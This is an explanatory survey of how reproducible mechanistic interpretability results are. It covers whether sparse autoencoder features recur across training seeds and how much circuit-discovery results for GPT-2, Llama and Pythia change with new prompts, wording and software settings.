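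Models with different components may still share a more general mechanism. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small models to predict a sequence with four possible states. The models' weights were almost entirely dissimilar, but each model had a three-dimensional subspace of its activations that was necessary and sufficient for the task. After alignment, these subspaces correlated at about 0.99. The task left little room for the models to differ, since the best prediction depends only on the current state.

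Schiffman also trained three models to do modular addition, where different solutions are possible. All three represented adding 1 as a rotation, like moving the hand of a clock, but they used different sets of rotations. The claim that models trained this way add by rotation held for all three seeds, but a claim about which rotations they use would have failed.

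## Retraining the explanation method: features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and retrain only the explanation method. They train several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the model's activations and change only the seed, so any differences between the learned dictionaries must come from the SAEs.

### How the seed affects an SAE

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation *ĥ*:

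*z* = σ(*W*(enc)*h* + *b*(enc))

*ĥ* = *W*(dec)*z* + *b*(dec)

Each feature has one row of *W*(enc), which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and one column of *W*(dec), which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *α* × penalty(*z*)

In a ReLU SAE, σ replaces negative values with zero, and the penalty is the sum of the strengths, which pushes small strengths towards zero. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. If the values before this step are 2.0, 0.3, −1.0 and 1.2, a ReLU SAE keeps 2.0, 0.3 and 1.2, and a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 keeps only 2.0 and 1.2.

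In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain that the training loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. SAEs trained with different seeds start from different weights, so they can end up at different optima.

In most of the experiments below, every run also used the same data in the same order. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) points out that this probably makes features easier to match, so runs with reshuffled data might agree less.

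### Matching features between runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They use two matching rules.

The one-to-one rule gives every feature its own partner. A procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The best-match rule gives each feature its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if another feature already has that neighbour. Suppose features *a*₁ and *a*₂ in one SAE have these similarities to *b*₁ and *b*₂ in another:

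| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| *a*₂ | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the best-match rule matches both *a*₁ and *a*₂ to *b*₁. The one-to-one rule pairs *a*₁ with *b*₁ and *a*₂ with *b*₂, because 0.95 + 0.20 is more than 0.30 + 0.80. This leaves *a*₂ without a match above the threshold. The choice of rule seldom matters in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules selected nearly the same features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

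A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. In GPT-2 small, activations have 768 dimensions, and the similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036. Lim and colleagues checked this on real dictionaries by randomly rotating one of them, which preserves the angles between its own directions but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. However, two "matching" directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart.

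Gerasimov and colleagues give each feature a reappearance rate, which is the share of other runs that contain a match for it. Suppose the most similar features in four other runs have cosine similarities of 0.91, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.88 to a given feature. At a threshold of 0.7, three of the four count as matches, so the rate is 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 raises the rate to 1, although the corresponding angles differ by only about four degrees. Reports of a reappearance rate should therefore include the threshold.

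Four runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a feature reappears. A feature whose true reappearance rate is 0.75 has a 32 per cent chance of reappearing in all four (0.75⁴). With 95 other runs, the standard error of its estimated rate is about 0.04.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared between two seeds only if one-to-one matchings of the encoder rows and of the decoder columns gave it the same partner, with both similarities at least 0.7. By this strict definition, only about 30 per cent of features were shared in a 131,000-feature SAE trained on a feed-forward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. For a 32,768-feature SAE on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42 per cent.

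They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. As runs were added, this share fell by less each time, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, although nine runs are limited evidence of what a hundred would show.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE could have missed the legal feature.

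Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few had rates near the middle. The researchers called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, 52 per cent of TopK features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. The remaining 38 per cent fell between the cut-offs, so sorting all features into two groups would hide considerable variation.

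The 30 and 75 per cent figures measure similar things, because the mean reappearance rate is also the average share of features that have a match in another run. But they are not directly comparable, because the experiments differed in several ways that affect the result.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
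| Features per SAE | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| What must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Share with a match | 30 per cent | 75 per cent |

Much of the gap remains when the model and dictionary size are nearly the same. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a version of Pythia-160M and found that 57 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, so on average more than 50 per cent must have a match. Paulo and Belrose found only 42 per cent, even though they trained on more data, which tends to increase agreement. Their stricter matching rule and the choice of activations may each explain part of the difference.

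Results also vary widely within one study. Gerasimov and colleagues found 0.5 per cent unstable features in one layer of Gemma-2 2B and 47 per cent in one layer of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger SAEs, but enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 22 to 9 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2. Longer training also reduced the unstable share in the main GPT-2 setting, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

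### ReLU and TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even when both had similar numbers of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in GPT-2. JumpReLU is a variant that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
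| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

With about 60 active features, the ReLU SAE was more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructed the activations less well. This difference in reconstruction does not fully explain the difference in stability, because the second ReLU SAE had more stable features than the first TopK SAE even though they explained almost the same share of the variance.

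Raising *k* makes TopK SAEs less stable. Lim and colleagues tested SAEs on Pythia-70m and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of two other runs. The stable share was 64 per cent at *k* = 64, 56 per cent at *k* = 128 and 3 per cent at *k* = 256. Most features at *k* = 256 never became active, but even among those that did, only about 16 per cent were stable.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about TopK. They argue that researchers should treat agreement between seeds as a standard test of an SAE and that good design can achieve that agreement. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs scored 0.80, higher than standard ReLU SAEs did.

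Song and colleagues' score is the average similarity of one-to-one pairs, so 0.80 does not mean that 80 per cent of features recurred. Four pairs with similarities of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6 also average 0.80, but only half reach 0.7. Rarely active features matched poorly, and the standard SAEs had a lower average because they had more of these features. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave each type of SAE its highest agreement score. These choices may explain why their ranking differs from that of the other two studies.

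Their score also ignores the sign of the similarity, as do the measures in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). This is questionable for SAEs because feature strengths are never negative, so two features with a similarity of −0.9 push the activation in nearly opposite directions and should not count as agreeing.

### What the unstable features contribute

If unstable features have little effect, researchers may be able to tolerate them. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by setting the strengths of randomly chosen features to zero. They measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the altered reconstructions replaced the original activations.

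Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. To compensate, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which on average removed about 1.6 times as many activations. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures, so their lower frequency cannot explain the result.

These are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in rare situations would barely affect them. The experiment therefore supports ignoring unstable features when trying to account for most of a model's predictions, but gives less support for ignoring them when trying to find a rare and dangerous behaviour.

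Descriptions of unstable features often concerned spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases or grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the unstable features' descriptions and 11 per cent of the stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

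Unstable features may still be useful. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from stable features pooled across runs and trained it a little further. Some of its features moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions helped with reconstruction.

### Different axes through the same plane

A feature can fail to recur even though both SAEs have found the same structure. Suppose a model represents hue as a position on a circle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. The circle lies in a plane within the much larger activation space. One SAE learns three directions in that plane, for red, green and blue. Another learns the three directions halfway between them, for yellow (60 degrees), cyan (180) and magenta (300).

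Both SAEs can describe every hue with at most two active features. The first represents red with its red feature at strength 1, and the second reaches the same point by adding its yellow and magenta features, each at strength 1. If the hues are spread evenly around the circle, both SAEs have the same reconstruction error and the same average number of active features, so neither has a lower training loss.

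Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7. The SAEs differ only in how they divide up the plane, but someone who compared the labels would conclude that they differed in which colours they showed the model to represent.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that models represent many concepts as smooth shapes rather than separate directions. They found such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days, colours, ages and temperatures. Moving an activation along one of these shapes, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly. An SAE can cover the same shape with many different sets of features, so they expect SAEs trained with different seeds to disagree.

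Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared subspaces, the higher-dimensional equivalents of a plane, among the features that failed to recur. These unstable features spread over about 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for an equal number of stable features. The main dimensions of one run's unstable features captured another run's unstable features almost as well as they captured those of their own run.

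This supports the subspace account, but the shared subspace has roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than a plane. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59 per cent of the squared length of an average direction, so a match between runs is more informative when it holds for a small number of dimensions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data to test whether shared subspaces can cause instability. They used 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Across seeds, the SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the learned features corresponding to the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The SAEs still recovered the plane itself more consistently than chance.

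Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain that low rate. If an SAE had learned 20 directions spread around the plane, almost any direction in the plane would have been within 46 degrees of one of them and counted as a match. The learned features must therefore have bunched together or partly left the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the experiment shows one possible mechanism but does not prove that it produces every unstable feature in a real model.

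Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary, with many similar neighbours, recurred more often, which seems to conflict with this account. They had expected the opposite, because a new run could choose slightly different directions there. In pairs of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded about 82 per cent of the time.

A crowded feature might match something in the other run only because it has more chances of landing near one. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features were active. The typical correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, while the second-best match was almost uncorrelated with the stable feature. The matches therefore seem to be the same features rather than arbitrary directions from a shared region. This check covers only features that recurred, and the subspace account concerns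 those that did not, so both can be correct.

Measuring crowding requires only one SAE, so it can help predict which features are stable without training more. A predictor based on crowding and five other simple measures ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activation frequency alone. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m worked on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the measures. Someone still has to train several SAEs once to fit the predictor.

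### Similar directions with different effects

Two features can add the same direction to the reconstruction but respond to different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features have the same effect on a model. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer of an image model, separately removed the contribution of the matching feature in another SAE, and compared how each removal changed the model's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

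Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed. The pairs include poor matches, because the one-to-one rule gives every feature a partner. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

A formula from the same paper shows why similar directions are not enough. The relative difference between what two features add at the edited layer is

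1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

where *c* is the cosine similarity of their directions, *ρ* is the cosine similarity of their strengths across inputs, and *r* is the overall size of the second feature's strengths divided by that of the first. Even with the most favourable *r*, this difference is at least 1 − *c*²*ρ*². Two features that are active on exactly the same inputs (*ρ* = 1) but have a direction similarity of 0.7 therefore differ by at least 0.51, twice the limit of 0.25. To meet the limit, *c* × *ρ* must be at least 0.87.

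This formula's predictions were wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs in the first set of test images. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore adequate for finding related features, but too low for a researcher to assume that one can replace the other when editing a model.

### Similar training results with different features

Some earlier reports of robustness to the seed relied on measures of a whole training run. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods of training SAEs on GPT-2 small. The standard method trains the SAE to reconstruct the activations, the end-to-end method trains it to reproduce the model's output, and a combined method trains it to reproduce both the output and the activations in later layers. The appendix on feature robustness shows that each method gave similar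 results with two seeds.

The main measures in the paper are the number of active features, the number of features in use and the increase in GPT-2's prediction error when the SAE's output replaces the activation. None of these identifies individual features. In the colour example, the red-green-blue and yellow-cyan-magenta dictionaries would score the same on comparable measures.

Braun and colleagues also compared the features directly. Standard and combined SAEs learned similar features with both seeds, but end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones, even though their training runs were robust to the change of seed.

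### Units of the model or one useful description

Braun and colleagues describe features as directions that researchers regard as a network's basic units of computation, and SAE features as approximations of those directions. If such units exist and SAEs can find them, independent training runs should converge on the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

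Song and colleagues defend the search for a unique dictionary with a theorem. Under this theorem, two SAEs must have identical dictionaries, apart from the order and scaling of their features, if both reconstruct every activation perfectly from *k* features, no two different sets of *k* strengths produce the same activation, and the data contain enough varied examples.

Real SAEs do not meet these conditions. The TopK SAE with 64 active features in the table above left about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained. The colour example breaks the uniqueness condition when *k* is 3 or more, because equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel out and give the same point as no features. For a dictionary of 16,384 features with *k* = 64, the theorem assumes more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Smaller datasets may be enough in practice, since Song and colleagues recovered known features from 50,000 artificial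 examples. The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible, but not that SAEs trained on language models have found it.

Their experiments also show that spare capacity can cause disagreement between seeds. When an SAE had 160 features for data built from 80, its best 80 matches had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the agreement between seeds was 0.77. The SAEs had found the true features, but the agreement score also covered the 80 surplus features.

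SAEs trained with different seeds can agree, yet their features may still depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared ReLU SAEs of equal size on GPT-2 and found that 94 per cent of features had a match above 0.7, but the features changed when they changed the dictionary size. Larger SAEs contained features that smaller ones lacked, and also combined several simpler features into one. For example, a feature for Einstein could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

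Leask and colleagues explain the combinations with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and describe the blue square with a single feature. Training favours the single feature because it favours having few active features. Every seed might then produce the same nine features, even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

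## Repeating a circuit search with new data, wording and settings

A tester can retrain an SAE with a different seed and change nothing else, but a circuit search usually has no training run of its own. Its result depends on the researcher's choice of prompts, the way the task is worded in them, and many settings in the search software.

### How a circuit search works

The usual test case is indirect-object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this. The model ranked the right name above the other 99.3 per cent of the time. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a final group copies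 the remaining name to the output.

Automated searches look for such circuits in six steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above. In the corrupted prompt, a new name replaces the second "John", as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". "Mary" is no longer a better answer than "John".
2. Choose a measure of the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
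3. Patch one edge. Run the model on the clean prompt, but make one connection carry the values it had on the corrupted prompt, and record how much the measure changes.
4. Do this for every edge, and average each edge's scores over many pairs of prompts.
5. Keep the edges with the largest average scores, ignoring the sign, and drop any that lead nowhere.
6. Test the result by running the model with every edge outside the circuit carrying corrupted values.

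Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score from the third step as

*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) = *Y*(*x*, with edge *e* as it was on *x*′) − *Y*(*x*)

where *x* is the clean prompt, *x*′ the corrupted one and *Y* the measure. If patching an edge lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.9, the edge's score on that pair is −0.6.

Exact patching is slow because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each needs its own run for every pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once by multiplying the change in each edge's value by the slope of the output at the clean prompt. The estimate can be badly wrong if the slope varies. Suppose an edge's value is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output rises by 1 for each unit up to 2 and then stays flat. Patching the edge lowers the output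 by 2, but the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP scores the edge 0. EAP-IG, a refinement, averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. Here, the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × (−4) gives the correct score of −2.

Another widely used method, ACDC, removes edges one after another and restores only those whose removal changes the output by more than a chosen threshold.

### From small differences in score to different circuits

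The fifth step uses each edge's continuous score to decide whether to keep the edge. Suppose a researcher runs a search on each of two sets of prompts and keeps the three highest-scoring edges from each.

| Edge | Average score, first set | Average score, second set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.51 |

No score changes by more than 0.03, but the first circuit is A, B and C and the second is A, D and E, so their Jaccard index is only 0.2.

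Differences of this size are easy to get by chance. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for the edges of GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that an edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. If such an edge has a mean score of 0.5, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.25/√100 = 0.025. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which for the same mean score gives a standard error of more than 0.05. Halving either standard error would take four times as many prompts.

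Exact patching always gives the same score for the same edge and pair of prompts, so if exact scores vary across prompts, the edge matters more on some prompts than on others. The additional variation under EAP comes from the approximation. A larger dataset makes the average more precise with both methods, but a precise average can still describe a typical prompt poorly.

Redundancy in the model also makes circuit searches unstable. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name to the output only when the usual heads are knocked out. In the extreme case, either of two edges can do the whole job, so patching one alone has no effect and both score zero. ACDC would remove whichever edge it tested first and then have to keep the other, so the circuit would depend on the order of testing.

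### New samples of prompts

Méloux and colleagues repeated EAP-IG searches on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model continues a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1332 to the year 13" with a later year. They varied the data by resampling the prompts 100 times with a bootstrap, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts.

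The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under bootstrap resampling, 0.790 with new datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. These averages are not directly comparable because the paraphrase test left out subject–verb agreement. The table shows only the combinations that appear in all three tests.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
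| Llama, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, indirect object | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| **Mean** | **0.43** | **0.75** | **0.80** |

The bootstrap figure falls to 0.43 on matched combinations. Subject–verb agreement had raised it, partly because GPT-2 small scored a perfect 1.00 on that task. Its circuit for the task had a single edge with the default settings.

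The first two columns make it doubtful that circuits are more sensitive to the sample of prompts than to their wording. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new datasets, so the two tests should give similar results for datasets of the same size, but their results differ. The quality of the circuits also differed. On the indirect-object task, Llama's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 per cent of examples in the bootstrap test, but on only 15 per cent with new datasets. The tests therefore probably differed in some other respect, such as the number of prompts.

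A circuit that disagrees with the model on two out of three examples explains little, even if it is stable. The bootstrap result for GPT-2 small on indirect objects is more informative, because those circuits disagreed with the model on only 11 per cent. The default settings gave a circuit of 20 edges, and two circuits of that size with a Jaccard index of 0.67 share 16 edges. Most of the circuit therefore recurs, but a claim about any particular edge would be risky.

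### New wording

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that circuits change when prompts are reworded because the model itself uses different circuits for different sentence templates. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from one task and compared them. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

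The differences can matter in practice. Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. The circuit found on that prompt reduced the margin to 0.07, while the circuit from the first prompt changed it to −0.22, making the wrong forms more probable. Someone who used the first circuit to control the model's verbs would have pushed the model toward the wrong forms on the second prompt.

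However, these two prompts are not paraphrases. The verb must agree with "senators", several words back, in the first prompt and with "parent", the last word, in the second. Because the relevant noun is in a different place, it would be surprising if the model used exactly the same edges for both.

Indirect objects are a better test of rewording, because the correct answer in every template is the name that isn't repeated. Wu and colleagues found template-dependent circuits there too, although on GPT-2 small even circuits of 6,000 edges did not reproduce the model's behaviour as closely as they wanted. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method that traces what causes each attention head to attend where it does and needs no corrupted prompts. GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the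 order of the two names, while those of Pythia-160M depended on smaller changes in wording. Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that either created the pattern.

Wu and colleagues cite the first version (October 2025) of a study by Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically. But the published version gives a mean Jaccard index of 0.80 under paraphrase, which looks hard to reconcile with nearly separate circuits for different templates.

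The two studies' results probably differ because Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. The indirect-object prompts in those datasets came from Wang and colleagues' generator, which mixes 15 templates. Suppose a model uses edges P and Q for one template and R and S for another, and each edge scores 1 on its own template and 0 on the other. Circuits from single prompts of different templates then share no edges. In a dataset with equal numbers of both templates, all four edges average 0.5. If rewording changes the mix to 60 and 40 per cent, two edges average 0.6 and two average 0.4. A search that keeps four edges will find the same circuit in both datasets, giving a Jaccard index of 1.

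The averaged circuit in this example is perfectly stable, but the model never uses all four of its edges on the same prompt. The circuit is evidence that each edge matters for some prompts in the dataset, but not that the model performs the task with one four-edge mechanism.

Averaging may not account for the whole difference. The studies used different scoring methods and very different circuit sizes, and Méloux and colleagues did no paraphrase test on subject–verb agreement, where Wu and colleagues found the clearest split. A direct check would run the search separately for each template and compare the overlap between templates with the overlap between two samples of the same template. If only the overlap between templates is low, the model is probably treating the templates differently. Wu and colleagues also kept each template separate when they studied resampling. Their own scoring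 method made circuits more stable between resamples, but differences between templates remained.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Whether it is depends on how many distinct circuits the model uses for the task. If the model uses only three circuits for thousands of templates, a researcher could still describe all three.

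### New settings

Two researchers using the same prompts can get different circuits if they choose different settings. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For the greater-than task, one configuration produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10. The two circuits shared three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of examples, so the usual test gives no reason to prefer either.

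Repeated searches leave out mostly the same edges, but they differ in which edges they include. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the greater-than task on GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of them.

The choice of scoring method can change a circuit more than the choice of task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the slope with a score from layer-wise relevance propagation. The study used five newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and described circuits as sets of components instead of edges. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at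 0.56.

### Explanations for a regulator

Mahale studied what this disagreement would mean for a legal document. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system". It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. A provider could use a circuit as evidence for such statements. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would file compatible statements.

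The study simulates those analysts' choices with a grid of settings for the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small, varying the search objective, the method of knocking out edges, the type of corrupted prompt, the performance measure, the threshold, the wording and the seed. Every option came from published software. Mahale registered the plan and the decision rules before the main run, so the results could not influence which combinations counted.

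One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of its main layers and size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

| Statement | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Mostly early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Mostly late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
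| Mostly late layers, moderate size | 8.7% |
| Mostly late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Mostly early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four other statements | 9.0% |

The chance that two combinations give the same statement is roughly the sum of the squared shares, or 0.27. The statements differ in 73.2 per cent of pairs, far above the 20 per cent that Mahale had set in advance as the threshold for a serious problem.

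As Mahale says, the two most common statements contradict each other, because one attributes the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. But the underlying circuits might not conflict, since a small late circuit could lie inside a large, mostly early one. Much of the 73 per cent comes from differences in how much of the model is included.

To remove that disagreement, Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The layers given in the statements then differed in 27.1 per cent of pairs (95 per cent confidence interval, 25.5 to 28.6).

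Even this lower figure can mislead, because it combines very different cases. About half of the equal-size pairs are 10-edge circuits, and over a third are 10,000-edge circuits. The next table gives the rates for some sizes, using a version of the statement that still mentions size. The overall rate for equal-size pairs under that version is almost the same, 27.5 per cent.

| Edges in circuit | Discovered circuits that differ | Random circuits that differ |
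|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Up to 200 edges, the discovered circuits agree more often than random ones, so the searches are finding something about the model. At 1,000 edges and above, the random circuits agree only because they are so large, and the perfect agreement among 10,000-edge circuits is just as uninformative. That agreement lowers the average disagreement rate to 27 per cent, but circuits small enough to be useful as explanations disagree about half the time.

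### Why a seed test is not enough

Mahale also calculated how often two analysts would still disagree if they shared one setting and chose the others independently.

| Shared setting | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Way of knocking out edges | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Wording | 72.3% |
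| Seed | 73.1% |

Sharing the seed made almost no difference. In this study, the seed determined which prompts were analyzed, so two analysts with identical prompts would have disagreed nearly as often as two with different prompts.

A researcher who changes only the seed can therefore miss most of the uncertainty. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a test of one search method with three seeds. The sets of components it found had mean Jaccard indices between 0.80 and 0.92 in all twelve combinations of model and task. Those circuits are stable across seeds with that method and those settings, but the test does not measure how much they would change with other settings.

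No single setting explains the disagreement. Even with the measure of performance fixed, nearly 60 per cent of pairs differed. To avoid it, two analysts would have to agree on several settings, and they would need a reason for those choices other than the agreement itself.

The 73 per cent rate applies to pairs of combinations in the grid, and real analysts might disagree less. Many would use the software's defaults, and some combinations may be unreasonable even though each of their options has appeared in published work. The surviving combinations were also unbalanced, with 52 per cent using one of the four measures (how much performance falls when the circuit is removed), because the threshold rule rejected most circuits under the other three.

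The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, with the criteria for success fixed in advance, but has not yet run it. Agreement could be higher or lower in larger models.

### Different circuits that may compute the same thing

All these comparisons treat two circuits as different if they contain different edges. This may be the wrong test, since a model may have many interchangeable routes for the same computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier study of non-identifiability, supports this objection. It examined whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation, and found several different circuits in small networks trained on logical functions that each reproduced the behaviour without error.

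Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested the objection on five Pythia models. The task was to copy a word from an earlier occurrence of a sequence, as an induction circuit does. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits, some from prompts with rare words and others from prompts with common words. Even two searches with words from the same frequency range gave different circuits. Their mean Jaccard index ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest, where each circuit shared a little over half its edges with the other. Using different frequency ranges for the two searches lowered the index by only another 0.01 to 0.03.

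The researchers then tested whether the edges that differed between conditions had different functions. They started with the edges common to all conditions, added those found only with words from one frequency range, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on words from other ranges was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the gain on words from the same range, which suggests that the added edges were not specialised. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuit's performance.

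Bayat Makou and colleagues included a control, because a test that never finds a difference would give the same result. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Their tests detected this difference, so their main result is good evidence that, for this task and method, circuits with different edges can perform the same computation.

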